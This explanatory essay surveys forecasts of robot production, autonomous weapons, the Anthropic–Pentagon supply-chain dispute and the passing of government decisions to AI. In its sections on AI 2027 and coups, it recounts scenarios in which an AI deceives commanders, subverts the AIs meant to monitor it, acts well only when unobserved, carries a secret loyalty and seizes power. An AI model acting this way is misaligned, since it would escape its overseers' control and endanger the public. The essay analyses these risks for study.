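How many people a robot replaces depends on its reliability, which is hard to judge from a demonstration of it folding laundry. Suppose a warehouse robot picks up an item every ten seconds, day and night, and an attendant needs five minutes to sort out each failure. At a 99% success rate, the robot fails about 86 times a day, and one attendant can look after only three robots. At 99.9%, one attendant can look after about 33.

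### Obstacles that better AI could shorten

Critics doubt that robots will soon match the dexterity and touch of human hands. Binder replies that how well a robot is controlled matters more than its hands. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. He also argues that an AI able to do every job that can be done remotely could operate a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require reasoning about space and predicting how objects behave.

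This argument is persuasive about what slow, careful machines could do, but less so about fast ones, because the ability to design a gearbox is different from the ability to catch a slipping glass. Still, a robot that works around the clock can move at a third of the speed of a person on an eight-hour shift and do as much in a day. Firms can also redesign the work, for instance by bolting a tool to the robot's arm so that it doesn't have to grip a handle. Better AI would help with both controlling the robots and redesigning the work.

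Robots also lack training data. AI companies trained language models on an enormous stock of text, but, as Forethought notes, data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. *AI 2027* forecasts that excellent simulations will supply some of it and large robot fleets will supply the rest. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would collect 23 years of experience every day. But it would be difficult to deploy robots in many kinds of work before they are useful, and data from ten thousand parcel sorters would help very little with plumbing. A superintelligence could probably learn more from each hour of data, but it would still need some real-world trials.

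Permits cause a different kind of delay, one that governments can abolish. Binder argues that robots banned in one American state will go to a neighboring state, and that a country that rejects them will fall behind one that doesn't. That may hold for factories in a desert, but robots that work among people, in hospitals and kitchens, need permission wherever those people are. AI can draft an application in seconds, but courts and public hearings proceed at the pace of the people involved unless politicians bypass them. If the United States and China jointly controlled the supply of advanced chips, as in *AI 2040*, a third country would find it hard to build a robot economy on its own.

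Some tasks may be impossible to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The bottleneck formula gives the same result when the elasticity is close to zero. Many people would still have jobs, however, so the argument supports rapid growth better than it supports near-total job loss.

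### Obstacles set by physical time

The scarcest parts are *reducers*, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million a year of the type used in load-bearing joints. If each robot needs six of that type, this is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, provided the whole supply goes to humanoids. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach this ceiling around the middle of 2028. More dexterous hands would lower the ceiling because they need more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if much of the industry copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

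Most other parts are plentiful, and reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips. Denain and Rivière think that supply could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. Factory capacity would adjust more slowly than robot designs. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although American firms can convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

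Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027, producers could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. In *AI 2027*, production of all new kinds of robot reaches an annual rate of 12 million within a year of the build-up starting. The forecasts aren't directly comparable, because Denain and Rivière assume human managers and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

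A superintelligence could cut the time lost to bad planning in building factories by designing the plant in advance, tracking every delivery and telling each worker what to install next. It could do less to shorten the time needed for concrete to set, for ships to cross an ocean, or for engineers to find out whether a new gearbox will last five years. Forethought accepts that doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks, and that this probably requires big advances in technology.

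Minerals and energy matter more after several doublings than at the start. Binder calculates that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly slow growth. But even a cheap material can hold up production while companies open new mines. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years instead of every year.

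Electricity supply would grow slowly from the start. Binder expects generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If each robot drew one kilowatt, a million robots would need 1 gigawatt and a billion would need 1,000 gigawatts, about 70% of current American generating capacity. Smelters and chip factories would need additional power.

A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human worker to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. The participant compares this to Waymo, whose self-driving taxis basically work but will take years to replace most human drivers. This slow forecast is closer to the fast ones than it sounds, because it still requires rapid growth. Starting from 16,000 robots, it takes about 13 doublings to reach 100 million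 and about 16 to reach a billion, or 13 to 16 years at one doubling a year. Forecasts of a billion robots by 2035 require a much shorter doubling time and a working prototype almost immediately.

### Who would buy the output

Factories that double their output every year need enough demand for it. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. Even if transfers let people without wages buy their share, this consumption would absorb less than four years of growth at one doubling a year, because a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings.

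After that, most of the demand would have to come from governments or from owners who wanted more factories for their own sake. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with their competitors. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, America and China create the special economic zones to speed up their military build-up. If economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival, so a frightened government might keep ordering machines long after consumers had enough.

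## Autonomous weapons and military command

In *AI 2027*, weapons orders help keep the robot factories growing. The military part of Kokotajlo and colleagues' story begins in late 2026, when the US Defense Department starts contracting directly with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but slow procurement delays the work. By February 2027, thousands of copies of OpenBrain's AI can search an opponent's computers for weaknesses at the same time, which defence officials consider a critical advantage. In August they worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

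The full arms race happens in the race ending. In 2028 OpenBrain's AI convinces American commanders that China is developing terrifying drones and missiles and preparing an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can withstand whatever China could build within a few months, and the commanders set aside their discomfort about removing people from decisions. Chinese AI systems make the same case in Beijing. By 2029 both countries have swarms of tiny lethal drones, larger drones to hunt them, new long-range missiles and new interceptors.

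The AI systems then propose a treaty under which each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed successor that is supposed to want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch the changeover, but they can confirm only which model is running, not what it is trying to achieve. Both of the old systems are misaligned, and the successor serves them rather than either government.

The first steps have already happened, slightly earlier than forecast. American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in classified systems before February 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The later steps require a superintelligence, an enormous number of robots and very fast testing, since engineers find out whether an interceptor works by firing it at a target. The mutual fear is easier to believe, and it doesn't depend on deceitful AI. Two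 defence ministries with honest but uncertain intelligence about each other could convince themselves they need the same build-up.

### When faster growth becomes military power

*AI 2040* raises the concern that a gap in growth rates could become a gap in military power. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. After ten years, he writes, America would be nine times bigger and could easily crush its rival. If the two economies start at the same size, the ratio between them is

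(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ = 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

so his figure is right. But ten years of such growth would make the American economy about 9,500 times larger than at the start, while the plan's authors expect world output to rise about 200-fold in the 2030s. A shorter period is more realistic and still worrying, because America would be about twice China's size after three years. At ordinary rates, such as 5% against 2%, the faster economy would pull ahead by only about a third in ten years.

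Military power also depends on how much of its output a country spends on weapons and how quickly its factories can switch to making them. Nuclear weapons let a small economy deter a much larger one, so the richer country could "easily crush" a nuclear-armed rival only if it had also found a defence against them. The most dangerous period may come early, when the slower country can see that it is falling behind but can still fight. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown.

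Under Plan A, countries confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. The plan's cap of one doubling a year would also rule out the 150% growth in Alexander's example.

### Four degrees of autonomy

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It helps to separate four tasks that a machine might take over.

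| Task | What the machine does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Finds its own way to a place | Routine; cruise missiles have done it for decades |
| Target recognition | Picks out a vehicle or ship in sensor data | In use, often with a person confirming the target |
| Decision to fire | Attacks without anyone approving the strike | Established in some missile defences; hard to verify elsewhere |
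| Planning and command | Proposes or chooses targets, timing and forces | AI proposes; the Pentagon says people decide |

The international debate over autonomous weapons is mostly about the decision to fire. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. These weapons don't have to use AI. Some warships have carried guns with an automatic mode since about 1980, because a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

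In practice, recognition and firing are hard to separate. If an operator picks a tank and the drone's software follows it for the last part of the flight, a person has made the decision. But the software might lose that tank and attack a similar one nearby, in which case the machine has made the decision. The two strikes would look the same to an outside observer, and Anews notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in an attack.

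A planning program used in military command could affect far more lives than a single drone, even though it fires no weapons, because it influences which places the armed forces attack.

### Drones in use and on order

Most small attack drones in Ukraine began as remote-controlled aircraft, and jamming can cut their radio link to the operator. Machine guidance lets a drone finish its flight without the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that machine guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. Her estimate doesn't come from a controlled test, but even a much smaller gain would be worth paying for.

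Machine-guided drones were still a small share of Ukraine's total in mid-2025. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, enough for less than 2% of the roughly two million drones that Ukrainian officials said the country had made in 2024. There is no reliable public count of how many drones in use today have machine guidance, let alone how many choose their own targets.

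Deliveries of autonomous systems can fall far behind targets. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. At the end of the two years, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since ordered the creation of a manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership, according to Williams (2026) in *Under new management*. On 30 September he launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, supply boats and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 fiscal year. Myers and Tucker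 (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up its own part of the command.

These are organisational plans rather than deliveries. The Senate would have to confirm the new commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that an October letter from the project's leaders doesn't say when operational testing will begin.

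China publishes no comparable targets or delivery figures. It displayed models of uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles at a parade in September 2025, but the parade did not show how many it has. Its industrial capacity may matter more than its current stock, since Chinese companies make most of the world's commercial drones and could build military ones in a long war.

### AI in targeting and planning

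The Pentagon already uses AI to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, and for routine work such as maintenance and supply, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The same report says that American technology companies helped Israel track targets in Gaza and Lebanon. Civilian deaths there rose steeply, raising fears that the tools had contributed. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many of those deaths would have happened without AI.

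The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says a human initiates them at present. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

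A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that in June the department announced tools that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Commanders would still make the choice.

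How much human review means depends on the workload. If a system proposes 300 targets a day and two officers split them, each working an eight-hour shift, they have just over three minutes for each target. That may be enough to confirm a warship at sea, but it is hardly enough to find out who lives in a building. An army can therefore require human approval for every target and still leave nearly all of the decision to the machine.

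### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armed forces that rent AI from private companies have to deal with the companies' conditions. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Negotiations broke down in February 2026. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

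On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and the department could reasonably fear that it would block functions the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a supplier does and not why.

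Seventeen former national security officials have asked the court to reconsider. They argue that the Pentagon announced its decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards, and that the ruling will discourage companies from building in safeguards. Anthropic requested a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

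Company policy seems to do little to limit autonomous weapons if the customer can punish a supplier that refuses and buy from another. It would be more effective if all the leading companies set the same conditions. Either way, the case gives governments a motive to acquire models that no outside company can restrict. *AI 2027* describes the government and its leading AI company growing steadily closer, and did not predict that a government would drop an AI company as a supplier.

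### What pushes autonomy forward and what holds it back

Drones have gained machine guidance probably more because of jamming than because of any theory of future war, but jamming doesn't make autonomy inevitable. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect, so a person can keep control to the end of the flight.

The need for speed is a reason to automate weapons, especially in defence, when missiles or drones arrive faster than a crew can approve each shot. Speed matters less in an attack on a fixed target such as a bridge. A shortage of soldiers is a broader reason to automate. If each drone needs its own pilot, an army can fly only as many drones as it has pilots, whereas one person might supervise ten that steer themselves. Fear of a rival adds to the pressure, because neither side can be sure how much the other has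 automated.

The main technical obstacle to autonomous weapons is reliability, which depends heavily on where they are used. If software classifies vehicles correctly 99% of the time, and 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in a region are military, it will flag 99 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones as targets, so half its targets will be civilian. On a front line where 9,900 of the 10,000 are military, it will flag about 9,800 military vehicles and only one civilian one. The same software could therefore be tolerable at the front but disastrous in a city. An enemy can also cause more errors by disguising vehicles.

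An autonomous weapon also has to tell friend from foe. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Crews were supervising the highly automated batteries. The incidents show that supervision is a poor safeguard when people have seconds to decide and little reason to distrust the screen.

Commanders have their own reasons for caution, since they answer for what their forces do. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that people must first be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press. The law of war is another reason for caution. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm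 to civilians and take feasible precautions. The last two duties require judging a whole situation rather than recognising an object.

### Whether competition makes armies faster than firms

In wartime, armed forces often adopt AI faster than firms do, as one would expect given that losing a war is worse than losing customers. Ukrainian units can try a new drone within days and see whether it works. Armies also avoid some of the delays that insurers face, since a commander can order staff to use a system and courts rarely hold armed forces liable for decisions in combat.

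The pressure to automate is weaker in peacetime. A firm learns every month whether its rivals are taking its customers, but an army may go decades without fighting its main rival. Replicator missed its target by a wide margin even though it was motivated by fear of China. Military AI is also harder to test. An insurer can check an AI agent on tens of thousands of ordinary claims, but no army has a large record of battles against the opponent it expects to face, and that opponent will adapt.

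Military competition probably speeds up the adoption of software for analysis and planning, which needs no new factories and which officers can overrule. Once fighting starts, it speeds up the adoption of nearly every kind of military automation. It is much weaker evidence that a country at peace will let machines decide whom to attack by 2035. A war between major powers could change that within months, so forecasts of military automation depend partly on how likely such a war is.

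### The rules as they stand

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023. It requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This standard doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons either, but senior officials must review most new types before development and again before fielding.

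In early June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its 2023 directive to take account of AI's progress. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement. Until one appears, the 2023 directive is the best guide to American policy, and the revised targeting doctrine gives some indication of what may follow.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the existing law of war applies to them. Countries have discussed such weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that covers mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts instead has two years to develop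 an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine has more reason than most countries to want such weapons, but it was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

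Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as a group of countries did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage smaller countries from buying them, but it would do little about an arms race between the largest producers.

Commitments on nuclear weapons are narrower but include the main rivals. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. These are political statements without inspections, and they cover only the decision to launch. A government could still use AI to interpret warnings of an attack or to advise a leader on how to respond. Because a leader might have only minutes to check a warning, a person could keep the final say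 and still depend almost entirely on AI's assessment of what was happening. *AI 2040* would eventually go further and give trusted AI a veto over launches.

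## Passing decisions in companies and governments to AI

Final decisions could pass to AI by habit, as officials and managers get used to approving whatever it recommends. A minister with a week to choose a supplier could come to rely on AI as heavily as a president with minutes to check a missile warning, because its advice has usually been good. A few people, or the AI itself, could also use its abilities to seize power, or a legislature could deliberately hand over authority.

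### Habit and seizure in *AI 2027*

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI system gains power without any law putting it in charge. In 2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, and other AI models are supposed to monitor it. But the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and it has completely subverted the monitoring.

Kokotajlo and colleagues make this trust believable by having the AI behave well nearly all the time. It breaks a rule only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it, and when it gives advice, it plays down arguments for anything against its interests. Critics have predicted disasters that never came, so people stop listening to them. The safety evidence is hard to dispute because superintelligent systems wrote it. By late 2029 leaders and managers are only pretending to do their jobs. In the story, people probably lose their last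 chance of keeping control at the end of 2027, about two and a half years before the AI attacks them.

The habit of trusting the AI's advice without checking it therefore makes the later seizure possible. For this to happen, the AI must be reliable on everything its users can check and deceptive only about things they can't. If it sometimes gave visibly bad advice, people would keep checking it.

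In the slowdown ending, the AI obeys an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's rules. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the most powerful models, so nobody can secretly ask the models for help against the others. During the 2028 election, the committee gives both main parties equal access to the AI, partly because a member might otherwise talk to the press. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, and the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow.

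Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect this arrangement to last. Once people understood how much power the committee had, they would demand it back, and the committee would have to give it up or use the AI to end democracy. A split committee might give up its power, because dissenting members could alert Congress and the AI wouldn't be working for only one side. But ambitious members could purge the others, and the AI could offer them a plan with very little risk of failure. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave both outcomes open, but suggest that the members would probably settle the matter in 2028 without the public noticing.

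In the same ending, China's AI sabotages the government's attempts to suppress protests in 2030, and a bloodless coup succeeds with the help of drones. The American and Chinese superintelligences have planned the coup for years. The free elections that follow make it easy to overlook the AIs' role in overthrowing the government.

### How a small group could take power

The main study of such seizures is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought. They start from the fact that taking and keeping power has always required many people to cooperate. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and parliament voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems in their place might carry out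 such orders fully.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to him personally. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to later ones they help build. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. In *AI 2027*, some executives consider giving the AI such a secret loyalty, but they hold back partly because they fear that their allies, or the AI, would betray them.

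The danger is also domestic, as a comparison with nuclear weapons shows. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo points out that a president can't use the nuclear arsenal to become dictator, because threatening to bomb the country's own cities would do little to help win a political struggle at home. Superintelligence would help with every part of such a struggle, from drafting decrees to identifying generals who might object.

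A coup would require far fewer robots than automating the economy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, provided the rest of the army didn't intervene. A shortage of robots would therefore delay the replacement of manual workers much longer than it would delay a seizure of power. But nobody has yet carried out a coup with robots, so the argument that one could succeed relies on analogy and on abilities that AI doesn't yet have.

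Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that developers could train military AI to follow its best interpretation of the law in a constitutional crisis, or to stand aside and leave the matter to human soldiers. But the first option would let the AI decide what the law means, as a supreme court does, and the second works only while there are enough human soldiers to affect the outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues also suggest sharing the best AI capabilities widely, so that no faction has much better advice than its opponents.

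Sharing would help countries as well as factions. According to CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners, which would threaten the sovereignty of others, particularly the European Union. A government that rented all its AI from abroad could lose control of its administration even without a coup.

### Losing influence without a coup

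People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improved only step by step. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need their work and cooperation.
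3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others, for example when companies use their profits to change the law.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

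Individual income and payroll taxes have brought in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in recent years, so the government has a financial reason to want people educated, healthy and employed. It also needs them as soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order. If most revenue came from a few AI companies and machines did the policing, the government would lose much less by neglecting or mistreating its citizens.

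Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which live off oil or similar income and so can ignore their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how far oil causes autocracy. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in the state's source of income if they are in place first. But Norway is a mild test, because its government still needs Norwegians to staff it.

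People who lose their wages could still have income from shares, land and pensions, and shareholders can tell a company what to do. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich in absolute terms, but expect their share of economic influence to shrink. Ownership is also very unequal, and it lasts only as long as the state enforces it. People who own little would depend on something like the citizen's dividend in *AI 2040*. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens who once paid for the government would live on its payments, giving it economic leverage over them.

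Votes may protect people better than the argument implies. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments treat them fairly well because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and human officials count the votes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing laws were. A state that could predict and stop every protest would also have less reason to fear its voters.

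Another hope is that everyone will have a loyal AI adviser. Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar, AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with the pace of events, but they don't think loyal AI is sufficient. Even if the AI in each company and ministry serves that institution faithfully, the combined result may be something no voter wants. Loyal advisers would help people notice this and organise against it, but they couldn't restore the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

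How many decisions pass to AI depends largely on whether competition forces institutions to hand them over. A trading firm that insists on human approval for each trade will lose to one that doesn't, but a benefits agency has no competitor, and a country can keep human judges without falling far behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI to work only temporarily, because the countries that gave up the most human control might end up with the strongest economies. Their argument is plausible for factories and armies but much less so for courts.

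*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed supervision, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The argument also includes no date. Governments would stop depending on workers very quickly if machines did 85% of all labour by value in 2035, as in *AI 2040*, but would need workers' taxes into the 2040s if adoption continued at the present pace.

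### A planned handover in 2040

In *AI 2040*, people deliberately hand over authority to AI around 2040, about five years too late to support a claim about the mid-2030s. The handover depends on someone having worked out how to make AI trustworthy by then. Otherwise, the pause in AI development can continue indefinitely.

Under the arrangement Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, AI receives the "sovereignty layer" of government, while people keep the "policy layer", which covers day-to-day decisions. For example, the American president alone can now order a nuclear launch. After the handover, the president would still set policy on taxes, treaties and troops, but a fully aligned AI would control the missiles. If someone attempted a coup and ordered a launch for no reason, the AI would refuse. Alexander reasons that once AI can be trusted, the remaining dangers, such as nuclear war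 or cheating on the US–China deal, come from people.

The layers are harder to separate than this example suggests. A naval blockade is a policy decision, but it could start a nuclear war. If the AI can forbid blockades, people have lost control of part of foreign policy, and if it can't, it may be unable to prevent the war. In an emergency, the AI would probably decide which layer a question belongs to, because it controls the weapons.

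The handover would also be difficult to undo. A veto that the president could switch off wouldn't stop a president who was attempting a coup. People would therefore have to be right about the AI before they gave it the veto, and several readers of the plan doubt that they would be:

- *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, notes that the plan relies heavily on lie detectors for both people and AI, and gives about a 70% chance that they will work in time. An AI that wrongly believed itself to be aligned would presumably pass such a test.
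- Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people who work with AI on this problem to settle on wrong answers.
- Richard Ngo, who helped to critique drafts of the plan, would prefer a slower handover. The same article reports that the plan's authors would too.

One of those authors concedes, in a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, that it may be very difficult to make AI good enough at philosophy to be given such questions. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls the handover by far the most speculative part of the scenario and notes that it appears only in an epilogue.

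In Plan A, people also hand over a good deal of decision-making to AI out of habit, and they do so much earlier. In the 2030s voters, politicians and journalists consult AI forecasters about which policies will work, and Alexander gives this as the reason American politics improves so much. By the time people vote on giving AI the sovereignty layer, they will have been taking its advice for years, probably including advice on how to vote.

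### What officials and managers already delegate

In reality, people still sign nearly every important decision, although they don't always make it themselves. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. The official decree made Rama legally responsible for what it does. A month earlier, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had said that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT.

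In 2025, ProPublica reported that a computer program had flagged more than 2,000 US Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. The program read only the first few pages of each contract, and it valued some contracts at $34 million when they were worth about $35,000. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them.

Courts have had similar trouble. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted that their staff had used AI to help draft rulings that contained serious errors. The judges' signatures identified who was responsible for the rulings but did not show that anyone had checked the text. Both judges withdrew the rulings after lawyers pointed out the mistakes.

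Benefit agencies have gone furthest in removing people from decisions, using much simpler software. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year and compared the result with their fortnightly benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those spent out of work. The government abandoned the scheme after raising about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

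In Michigan, a system called MiDAS accused unemployed people of fraud, often without any staff looking at the case. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. In other cases, where staff had played some part, the error rate was lower but still 44%.

Few institutions publish how often their staff overrule a machine, but Poland is an exception. From 2014 its job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Caseworkers could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Poland scrapped the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against part of it.

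A low figure like this doesn't prove that staff obeyed blindly, since they would rarely need to overrule a system that was usually right. A better test is whether they overrule it when it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined child-welfare decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores, although nothing on the screen identified them. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that Kentucky judges changed how they set bail when they had to consider risk scores, but gradually went back to their old habits.

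The difference probably lies in the job. Allegheny's staff had other information about each family and the authority to act on it, and judges are used to deciding for themselves. A caseworker with too many cases to investigate each one has little reason to disagree with the software. Better AI would make disagreement even rarer, and staff who seldom find mistakes may stop looking for them.

Companies can delegate more freely than governments because fewer rules apply to them. Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and the company said that employees reviewed each case before dismissing anyone. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam found that in several cases this review had been little more than symbolic. AI has hardly any formal power at the top of companies. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI system a non-voting observer on its board in 2024.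 Anthropic's research may be the most delegated skilled work on record, and people still supervised the 26% of it that Claude led.

These cases are weak evidence about the accuracy of the AI systems in the scenarios, which would be vastly better than Robodebt, but stronger evidence about how institutions behave. Several governments let software make, or effectively make, decisions about poor people's incomes, and stopped only after courts, journalists or the victims exposed the errors. An AI whose mistakes were rarer and harder to understand might not provoke the same reaction.

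### What slows a legal handover

Liability requires a person who can be punished. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, allows only human beings to serve as directors. A director who follows AI advice can still lose a lawsuit, and a doctor can lose a licence, so both have a reason to keep checking the advice. That reason could disappear if insurers found that AI made fewer costly mistakes than people. They might then charge more to cover directors who ignored its advice.

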